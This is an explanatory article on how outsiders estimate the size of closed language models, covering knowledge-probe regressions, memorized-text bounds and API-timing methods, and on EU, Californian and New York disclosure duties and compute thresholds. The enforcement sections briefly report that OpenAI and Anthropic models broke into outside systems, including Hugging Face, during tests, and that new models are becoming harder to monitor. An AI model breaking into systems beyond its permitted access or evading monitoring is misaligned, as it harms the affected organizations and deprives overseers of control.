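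Further down the same page, a table lists GPT-4o at "200B" with no range. OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o, since the two have the same pretraining loss. The table also lists gpt-oss-120b at 116.8 billion, an exact count that OpenAI published. Thompson italicizes estimates, but anyone who copies the numbers into a spreadsheet as plain text loses the italics.

GPT-4o's estimated size is 1.7 times that of gpt-oss-120b. If Erdil's range also applies to GPT-4o, the model could be anywhere from slightly smaller than gpt-oss-120b to more than three times as large.

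The agreement between Erdil and Thompson also makes the figure of 200 billion parameters look more certain than it is. Thompson grades an estimate as higher confidence when more independent signals support it. This is sensible if the signals are independent, but two analysts who both work from OpenAI's prices and benchmark scores can make the same mistake. Thompson also lists an estimate of about 720 billion parameters, based on how many facts GPT-4o can reproduce.

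## Can a model's answers reveal its size?

A model's answers can give a rough idea of its size. On open-weight models, the best-known method usually estimates the parameter count to within a factor of two. Its estimates for the largest closed models are far less certain. One estimate fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion when two critics corrected the scoring and removed bad questions.

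The method depends on the difference between skills and facts. A small model can learn a procedure for addition and apply it to any sum. But no procedure gives the founding year of National Pingtung University of Education (1940), so a model must store the year in its parameters to reproduce it.

A parameter can hold only a few bits of information. The critique *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates 1.4 bits and cites published estimates as high as 3.6. A year picked from 512 equally likely ones takes nine bits to store. A model that stores a billion such years therefore needs at least 2.5 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each, or 6.4 billion at 1.4 bits each, plus more for everything else it can do.

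However, nobody can ask a model a billion questions. The answers to 1,400 questions of this kind would fit into fewer than 10,000 parameters, so a high score on such a test is, by itself, almost no evidence of size. Researchers instead treat the questions as a sample of the model's knowledge and compare its score with those of models whose size is public. Most errors in the size estimates come from this comparison.

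### Li's 1,400 questions

Bojie Li, chief scientist at the startup Pine AI, released a test called Incompressible Knowledge Probes in April 2026. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Li took 557 of them from Wikidata, a public database of facts, had GPT-5 write 401, and added 97 by hand. The other 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and the name of a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person.

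Questions were sorted by difficulty using six "landmark" models, ranging from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 0.5B at the bottom to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top. A question went into a landmark's tier if that model answered it correctly and the next one down didn't. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Portugal, while the top tiers contain only questions about Wikidata facts and researchers.

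A correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. On the researcher questions, the right field without any supporting detail scored 0.5. Li averaged the scores within each tier and then across the seven tiers, and fitted a line to the results of 89 open-weight models, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(N)

Here N is the total parameter count in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 0.147 to the score. Size accounted for about 92% of the variation in scores. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.59.

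Running the formula backwards gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score. A score of 0.718 gives (0.718 − 0.132) ÷ 0.147 = 3.99, and 10 to that power is about 9,700, which means 9,700 billion parameters, or 9.7 trillion. That was Li's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it spread widely on Twitter. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 trillion.

Some of the other estimates should have raised doubts. Li put GPT-4o at 720 billion parameters, the same figure as in Thompson's table, and o1 at 3.5 trillion, but the two probably share a base model and so should be about the same size. Opus 4.6 came out at only 2.4 trillion when it answered without reasoning first, but switching reasoning off doesn't remove parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out at 41 trillion, but the test's design inflated its score, because the sixth tier consists of questions it had answered correctly.

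### Why the largest models move most

The formula's estimates for the largest models are very sensitive to small changes. One extra percentage point on the score raises the estimated size by 17%, whatever the size. A change in the slope of the line is worse, because its effect grows with distance from the middle of the calibration data.

Suppose the slope were 0.160 instead of 0.147 and the line still passed through the same score for a model with 30 billion parameters.

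| Score | Size with a slope of 0.147 | Size with a slope of 0.160 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.349 | 30 billion | 30 billion | None |
| 0.449 | 144 billion | 127 billion | −12% |
| 0.718 | 9.7 trillion | 6.1 trillion | −37% |

The slope is only 9% steeper, but the largest estimate falls by more than a third. The last model scores 0.369 above the 30-billion-parameter one, and dividing 0.369 by the slope gives the number of tenfold steps in size between them. With the steeper slope, that number falls from 2.51 to 2.31, which divides the estimate by about 1.6, a large difference when the total is in the trillions of parameters.

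Small models strongly influence the slope because they sit at the far end of the line. A scoring rule that affected only models with under a billion parameters therefore changed the estimate for GPT-5.5.

### The replication

Benjamin and Lawrence, who post on LessWrong as Sturb and LawrenceC, reran Li's analysis using the code and questions Li had released. They found that the code set negative tier scores to zero, although Li's paper said it didn't.

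This floor mostly helps small models, which tend to guess when they don't know. If a small model answers 10 questions in a hard tier correctly, gets 150 wrong and declines 40, it scores (10 − 150) ÷ 200 = −0.70, which the floor raises to zero. A larger model with 80 right and 60 wrong scores 0.10 with or without the floor.

When Benjamin and Lawrence removed the floor, the average score of models below a billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while that of models above 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The line became nearly twice as steep, so each tenfold increase in size now adds about 0.28 to the score, and GPT-5.5's lead over mid-sized models corresponds to a much smaller difference in size.

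They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous, 86 about researchers and 45 from Wikidata. One was about which country Cape Simpson is in. The expected answer is "Greenland", but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. These checks mainly caught shared names, and the team also came across faults it couldn't search for automatically. For example, the answer key gives Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, so a model that answers "databases", the subject of Suciu's most-cited work, loses a point even though its answer is better. The key also had the wrong highest peak for Bangladesh.

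With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 41 trillion to 4.7 trillion. Estimates for models near the middle of the line barely changed. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, the estimate went from 589 billion to 564 billion.

The corrected line, however, fits the open-weight models less well. Removing only the floor cut the share of variation that size explains from 92% to 82% and widened the 90% range from a factor of 3.0 either way to a factor of 5.7. A reader of the post asked why a version that predicts known models less accurately should count as more correct. The objection is reasonable, and the critique doesn't really answer it. Benjamin and Lawrence see the sixfold drop as evidence that the method depends too heavily on choices that nobody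 can easily justify, and they don't claim that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters.

In a reply under the post, Li largely agreed and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and website in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them. Li then tried different combinations of penalty, floor and calibration models, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Using only the Wikidata questions raised the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 163 trillion. Li concluded that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

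### The revised estimates

Li's revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, so they score zero, as refusals do. No tier can have a negative score, so a floor would no longer change the results. Li also removed 89 faulty questions, enlarged the calibration set to 93 models from 19 developers, and now reports ranges.

In the revision, size explains 91% of the variation in scores. When Li left out each open-weight model in turn, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The method estimated the sizes of 72% of the models to within a factor of two and 86% to within a factor of three. The 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

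| Model | First estimate (trillions) | Critics' correction (trillions) | Li's revision (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 (3.2–29) | 1.5 (0.26–8.3) | 4.7 (1.5–15) |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 (1.4–12) | 1.3 (0.23–7.6) | 2.0 (0.6–6.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 (1.3–12) | 1.1 (0.2–6.5) | 0.7 (0.2–2.4) |

The ranges for each model overlap, but that isn't independent confirmation, because all three columns come from mostly the same questions and calibration models.

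xAI's models provide a better test, since Musk has put both Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters. The revised method gives 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4. Both are about a third too low but well inside the stated range.

Dropping the penalty created a new problem with cautious models. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 51.1%, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores 72.6%. The revised line (score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)) gives about 50 billion parameters for Sonnet 4 and 1.1 trillion for 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic is unlikely to have shrunk the model twentyfold. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet only 15%, so most of the gap probably comes from a change in how willing the model is to guess. The Opus models show the same effect. Without reasoning, the estimates are 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus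 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8.

Li therefore treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds. Restoring a penalty for wrong answers would raise them, because a refusal would then lose fewer points than a wrong answer. With a penalty of 2 points, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. Both settings fit open-weight models about equally well, so the fit can't be used to determine which penalty is right. Li chose zero because it gives analysts fewer settings to adjust. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make the estimate for any particular model more accurate.

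### Recall follows total parameters

Three of Li's findings held up in every test that Benjamin and Lawrence ran. Recall rises steadily with the logarithm of model size. At a given size, recall has hardly improved since 2023, even though the densing law describes rapid gains on other benchmarks. In mixture-of-experts models, recall depends more on total parameters than on active ones.

The second finding is useful for estimating size. On GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, models of a fixed size have gained about two percentage points a month, so a line fitted to last year's models would greatly overestimate the size of this year's. A line fitted to recall of obscure facts should stay valid for longer.

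The third finding makes sense if a model spreads its facts across all its experts and the router picks the experts needed for each question. In Li's first version, total parameters explained 79% of the variation in mixture-of-experts models' scores, and active parameters explained 51%. In the revision, the figures are 67% and 41%.

Benjamin and Lawrence point out that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters and it is hard to see a trend across such a narrow range. When they compared prediction errors instead, the median was a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones. Still, they found that a mixture-of-experts model with about 600 billion total parameters recalls facts like a dense model of that size, and much better than a dense model with 37 billion. Recall can therefore be used to estimate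 total parameters, but it gives little indication of how much arithmetic the model does per token, which prices help to estimate.

### Shared wrong answers

Li also used the hardest questions to look for models that share weights. Two models trained separately may both give the correct year for an obscure founding, but if both are wrong, they are unlikely to give the same year. For each pair of models, Li took the questions both had answered wrongly and calculated how often their answers matched.

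GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, as expected of two versions of one model. The median for models from different developers was zero. Li takes 30% or more as a sign of the same underlying weights, 10 to 30% as a sign of a common ancestor, and less than 10% as a sign of separate training. By that standard, DeepSeek built V3.1 on V3 (23%), while OpenAI either trained GPT-5.1 separately from GPT-5 or changed it a great deal.

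These percentages are based on few questions. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 match on eight out of nine, or 89%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 match on eight out of 21, or 38%, which by Li's standard would mean that OpenAI and xAI use the same weights. Shared training data or chance is much more likely. Benjamin and Lawrence didn't check this part of the paper in detail, but they warn that the grading of researcher questions seems to favour Claude's habit of citing evidence, which could distort comparisons between companies.

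Li also set the 30% and 10% thresholds by looking at the results, and thresholds chosen that way often fail on new data. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) gives an example with a different fingerprint, the number of tokens an API reports for a given prompt. This fingerprint gave perfect results during development, but on models set aside for a final test, it detected only half of the related pairs it could assess. The paper recommends fixing all thresholds before the final test. Li's fingerprint has not yet had such a test.

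### Memorized books

Obscure facts are an imperfect test of size because they may appear in one developer's training data and not in another's. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead uses texts so common that nearly every large model must have been trained on them many times. The 37 texts include *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The model receives a snippet of 4 to 24 tokens from one of them and has to supply the next word. Larger models have memorized more of the texts and get more of the words right.

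Models do seem to have had similar exposure to these texts. When Nikolić ranked the texts by how well each model predicted them, the models' rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.91 between pairs of models. For four recent and obscure texts, the average was only 0.43.

Nikolić doesn't try to state a model's actual size, only a size that it must exceed. There are two ways to get this lower bound, and the method uses whichever gives the higher figure:

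- Nikolić combined each model's results into one number and fitted a curve of size against that number for 19 dense open-weight models, which range from 8 to 405 billion parameters. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two. The lower bound is half the estimate.
- A statistical test compares the new model with each of the 19. The bound is the size of the largest dense model that it clearly beats. Among the dense models themselves, about 90% of the test's verdicts that one model was larger than another were correct.

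Nikolić then tried the method on 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models. The lower bounds were all correct, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the models' true sizes.

| Model | Total parameters | Lower bound | Share of true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 billion | 151 billion | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 670 billion | 405 billion | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 405 billion | 40% |
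| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 111 billion | 28% |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1 trillion | 111 billion | 11% |

In the first row, the curve put WizardLM-2 at 302 billion parameters, well above its true size, and the bound was valid only because the estimate was halved. The test covered 16 models, and another 16 could easily include one with an invalid bound.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest bound among closed models, at 433 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4's bound was 405 billion, which rules out the 50 billion that Li's revised line would give it. This supports the view that Sonnet 4's refusals caused its low score. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 each had a bound of 111 billion.

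Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger, since three generations have the same bound. The open-weight results don't support this. Four models whose true sizes range from 397 billion to 1 trillion parameters got the same 111-billion bound, because they beat the 111-billion-parameter dense model in the reference set but didn't clearly beat any larger one. OpenAI's three models could differ in size by just as much. The comparison test also can't give a bound above 405 billion, the size of the largest dense model in the set.

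The method requires a model to answer without reasoning first, because extra computation could improve its guesses. That excludes OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro models. Training a model not to reproduce books word for word would make it look smaller.

### NightVision

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the third method, NightVision, which estimates a model's width, number of layers and total parameter count. It uses the probability that some APIs report for each token the model writes and the time the service takes to respond, rather than whether the model's answers are right. Earlier researchers had recovered the width of commercial models through API features that most providers have since removed or restricted.

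The researchers tested NightVision on 32 open-weight models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average. They were exact for four models and within 10% for 12.

For models above 3 billion parameters, the average error in the parameter count was about 53%. For a model with 10 billion parameters, a typical estimate would be around 5 or 15 billion. But this result assumes the width is known, which it wouldn't be for a closed model. When NightVision used its own estimate of the width, the average error rose to about 65%. For models below 3 billion, the error was often more than 100%.

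Ellis and colleagues also found that a good estimate of the width takes between 100 billion and a trillion tokens per model, with a median of about 400 billion. At $1 per million tokens, the median would cost $400,000, while the memorized-text test, which needs a few million tokens, would cost a few dollars.

The parameter count is NightVision's weakest result for the models people most want to measure. NightVision calculates it from the width and number of layers, assuming by default that a model has the proportions of Llama 3 8B, a dense model. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that assumption would give about 43 billion parameters instead of 1.6 trillion, even with the exact width and number of layers, because it leaves out nearly all of the experts. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the timing part on mixture-of-experts models in real services or on varied server setups.

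### From open models to closed ones

Researchers can test these methods only on models whose size is public, and the leading closed models may be larger than any of those.

| Method | Open-weight models used | Largest of them | Error on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's revision | 93 | 1.6 trillion | Median factor of 1.48; 90% range of 3.2 either way |
| Memorized texts | 19 dense, plus 16 mixture-of-experts as a check | 405 billion dense; 1 trillion mixture-of-experts | Bounds of 11–86% of the true size |
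| NightVision | 32 | 30 billion | 53–65% on average above 3 billion |

Li's estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 is about three times the size of the largest model used to fit the line. Li has only two calibration points above a trillion parameters and warns that the true uncertainty in that range is wider than a factor of 3.2. Li expects this source of uncertainty to shrink as developers release more open-weight models of that size.

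Differences in training are harder to deal with. One reader of the LessWrong critique expects developers to stop spending compute on very obscure facts and to rely more on synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Newer models would then know less than older ones of the same size, and a line fitted to the older models would underestimate their size. Estimates can also be too high. Li's revised method puts a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that NVIDIA had trained further at about 490 billion, seven times its true size. The limit on how much a parameter can store sets a true lower bound on a model's size, but an estimate from a fitted line can exceed the real size.

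All three methods let outsiders learn something about a model's size without the developer's help, but none can determine a closed model's exact parameter count. The two that test memory rank Anthropic's models in the same order, with Opus 4.6 above Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 far below both.

GPT-4o's score of 65.4% on Li's revised test corresponds to about 390 billion parameters, with a range from about 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion. Erdil's estimate, which doesn't depend on memory, is 100 to 400 billion for o1. If that range also applies to GPT-4o, a size between 120 and 400 billion would fit all three results. The 720 billion in Thompson's table comes from a version of the test that Li has since replaced.

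## What must developers tell regulators about size and design?

The EU requires developers to document a model's parameter count and architecture, but only the EU's own regulator can get the exact count, which it must request and keep confidential. California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models don't require developers to report size. In all three places, training compute helps determine which models face the strictest rules.

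### Parameters and compute in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has regulated general-purpose AI models since August 2025. These rules cover nearly every large language model on the EU market. The Act calls the company that puts a model on the market its provider. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers.

Parameter counts come up in four places in the Act. Recital 98, an explanatory paragraph, treats a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. The other three places are annexes:

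- artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists what a provider must document for the AI Office and national authorities. The list includes "the architecture and number of parameters", the number of data points, the training compute and the energy consumption.
- artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists what a provider must give downstream providers. Architecture and the number of parameters are on it, but training compute isn't.
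- Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of the third annex, lists what the Commission considers when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. The number of parameters comes first, followed by the size or quality of the dataset, training compute, benchmark results and the number of users, among other things.

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Providers of these models must test and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of its parameter count. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission and can contest the presumption.

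The European Commission also prefers compute for deciding which models count as general-purpose. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure.

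The two tests can give different results. One unnamed model in the guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Recital 98's billion-parameter test would include only the first model, and the compute test includes only the second. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission can make exceptions based on what a model can do.

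### How the guidelines count training compute

For the 10²⁵ threshold, providers have to add up all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of what to include and exclude.

| Providers must count | Providers need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other post-training | Benchmarks and other tests of the model |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is public |
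| Training any existing weights that the provider built into the model | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
| | Training separate reward models |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Calculations repeated to save memory |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. An operation counts the same whatever its precision, as it does in Epoch AI's database.

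The exclusion for teacher models can leave out most of the computation used to produce a small model. In the earlier hypothetical example, training a student with 8 billion parameters took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and running the teacher over the same text took another 8 × 10²⁴. The provider would probably have to count the teacher's run as synthetic data generation, bringing the total to about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the threshold. But it could exclude the much larger amount of computation used to train the teacher.

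Providers can calculate training compute from the hardware or from the architecture, the same two methods that Epoch AI uses. For some dense models, the guidelines allow the usual shortcut of 6 × parameters × tokens. They define "parameters" in that formula as the model's total number of parameters, which is right for a dense model. A provider of a mixture-of-experts model has to work out the operations per token instead.

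A footnote on when the shortcut is safe seems to contain a mistake. It requires a model's parameter count to be well above a twelfth of the number of input tokens. Every language model would pass, since a twelfth of a million tokens is only about 83,000. The scaling-law study it cites compares that twelfth with the model's width. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, and a twelfth of its maximum context is about 10,900, or two thirds of the width. That matches the 67% that attention adds to its operations per token at full length.

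Providers' compute estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%, which matters for models near the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek reported the pretraining figure of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP as the total, the true amount could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it could be above or below the threshold.

The pretraining figure is also incomplete. It is only 3 × 10²³ FLOP below the threshold, about the compute needed to train V4 Pro on another trillion tokens or have it generate three trillion. The figure leaves out the arithmetic for attention, which might close the gap by itself. DeepSeek could probably exclude the compute used to train the specialist models that the final model learned to imitate, but it would have to count the compute those models used to generate any non-public training text. V4 Pro therefore probably exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, but the published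 figures aren't enough to confirm it.

### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form that gathers the information listed in Annexes XI and XII in one place. Providers that sign the code don't have to use the form, but they must document everything in it and keep old versions for ten years. Those that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply.

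Each field in the *Model Documentation Form* has boxes showing who it is for. Downstream providers should receive their part without having to ask. The AI Office and national authorities get theirs only when the AI Office requests it. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only what is strictly necessary. All recipients must keep the information confidential. The code encourages providers to consider publishing some of it.

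The form divides size into two fields. The AI Office can get the total number of parameters to at least two significant figures. National authorities and downstream providers get only one of eight ranges:

- 1 to 500 million
- 500 million to 5 billion
- 5 to 15 billion
- 15 to 50 billion
- 50 to 100 billion
- 100 to 500 billion
- 500 billion to 1 trillion
- more than 1 trillion

That is less than Annex XII seems to require for downstream companies, since the annex lists the number of parameters and doesn't mention ranges. But the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main documentation duties, protects trade secrets when providers share information with these companies. The code may rely on that protection.

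A customer would often learn little from the ranges that outsiders haven't already estimated. Li's revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters, which falls entirely within the top range. The evidence on GPT-4o suggests 120 to 400 billion, which also fits within one range. A range would be more informative for Claude Opus 4.7, because Li's estimate of 0.2 to 2.4 trillion spans three ranges.

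The form doesn't specify whether the parameter count should include add-ons such as prediction modules, so DeepSeek-V3's developer could report either 6.7 × 10¹¹ or 6.9 × 10¹¹ parameters.

The form recommends describing the architecture in about 20 words and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example. The AI Office and national authorities can also get about 100 words on the main design specifications and the reasons for them. The form has no field for active parameters.

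### Filling in the form for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The table shows what each reader would learn about V4 Pro if DeepSeek used its published figures. The last row of figures assumes that the provider measures inference (running the finished model) with the form's example task, writing 100,000 tokens, and splits those tokens across many short texts.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
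|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 × 10¹² | More than 1 trillion | More than 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | No field | No field | No field |
| Architecture | About 20 words | The same | The same |
| Training tokens | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ | Nothing |
| Training compute | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, plus post-training | Order of magnitude only | Nothing |
| Compute for inference | 9.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | The same | Nothing |

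DeepSeek could write only "transformer", or it could use the 20 words to give useful detail: "Mixture-of-experts transformer with 61 layers, each with 384 routed experts and one shared; six routed experts run per token." A customer could work out from the longer description that only a small share of the model runs at a time.

Regulators can recover the active parameter count from the inference field. Dividing 9.8 × 10¹⁵ operations by 100,000 tokens gives 98 billion operations per token, and half of that is 49 billion, V4 Pro's active count. If the model generated the 100,000 tokens as one long text, attention would add nearly a fifth to the total, so regulators would also need to know the exact task, which is also on the form. The AI Office can request information that isn't on the form, so it could ask for the active count directly.

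National authorities get training compute only as an order of magnitude. V4 Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ becomes 10²⁴ if truncated and 10²⁵ if rounded, and a national official couldn't tell from either figure which side of the systemic-risk threshold the model is on.

DeepSeek might not have to provide any of this. Article 53 exempts models under a free and open-source licence from these documentation duties if their weights and the information on their architecture and use are public, unless the models pose systemic risk. If V4 Pro's licence qualifies, DeepSeek's duty to document the model depends on whether its training compute was slightly below or slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP. The public wouldn't lose much under the exemption, since DeepSeek has already published more about V4 Pro's design than the form requires.

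For closed models, some other fields on the form may be more useful than the size field. A provider that has modified someone else's model has to name the original, and all three kinds of reader can see this. If the rules treated Cursor as the provider of Composer 2, its customers would have learned about Kimi K2.5 from the form instead of finding traces of it themselves. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a description, where applicable, of how the software components fit together. That could cover a router like the one in GPT-5, but downstream providers don't receive this description.

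### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's access to the EU market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an analysis by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties.

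Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the requests two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said these companies hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

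The Commission did not name the recipients when it confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients but notes that no full list is public. Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Both companies' models had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests that summer, and the AI Office thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

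In November, the Commission sent both companies further questions. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

None of these accounts mentions parameter counts, architecture or training compute. The requests aren't public, so the AI Office may also have asked for completed documentation forms. But everything Virkkunen and the Commission's spokespeople have described concerns security, incidents and copyright, which are more urgent than a model's parameter count.

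Providers also have more time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into line with the rules. These include GPT-4o and o3, so even the AI Office may not yet have documentation for them.

The only document every provider must publish is the summary of training content. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries in early August and judged that 20 models still lacked one. If providers are this slow to publish a document that anyone can look for, some have probably neglected the confidential ones too.

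### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. A company that further trains an existing model must therefore add its own compute to the original developer's. The law's strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

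When a developer releases a model above the threshold, it has to publish a transparency report containing:

- its website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them

The larger developers also have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators, and publish a general framework for managing such risks. The law doesn't require developers to disclose parameter count, architecture or training compute. If the law requires a report for a model, its training compute must have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. But developers also publish similar documents for models that the law doesn't cover, so a report alone doesn't show that a model passed that threshold.

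New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow SB 53 closely, including the 10²⁶ threshold, and it doesn't require developers to publish a model's size either. One main difference is that developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

虎嗅网 reports that Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act applies to developing models as well as releasing them, although its main disclosure duties begin at release.

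The table applies the EU and state thresholds to four models with public figures, using pretraining compute only.

| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) | Above 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | Above 10²⁶ (California and New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Too close to call | No |
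| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |

### Other countries

The EU's AI Act appears to be the only major AI law that lists the number of parameters by name. Other countries' main AI laws don't seem to require developers to publish that number. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, attaches safety duties to models above a compute threshold, which the government set at 10²⁶ FLOP. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to explain the source, scale and type of their training data, and how their algorithms work, when inspectors ask. The rules don't mention model size, though an inspector could presumably ask about it.

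### Do compute thresholds cover the right models?

Anthropic supported SB 53 but now thinks its threshold is too high. When Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, he argued that a threshold at that level could miss capable models. IT之家 reports that he cited the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site, and said that relying on the threshold alone had left it outside the rules. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' training compute, so outsiders can't check his claim.

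Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the proposed and existing thresholds. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, not only the size of single training runs.

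The rate of progress supports a lower threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a tenfold drop takes about 15 months. SB 53 became law in September 2025, so a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 would cover roughly the same capability as 10²⁶ did then. By early 2028, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold tenfold again. At the older estimate of threefold a year, they would have about two years between cuts.

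Recital 111 of the AI Act calls compute only one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities and says the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. SB 53 doesn't let regulators add individual models in this way, but it requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

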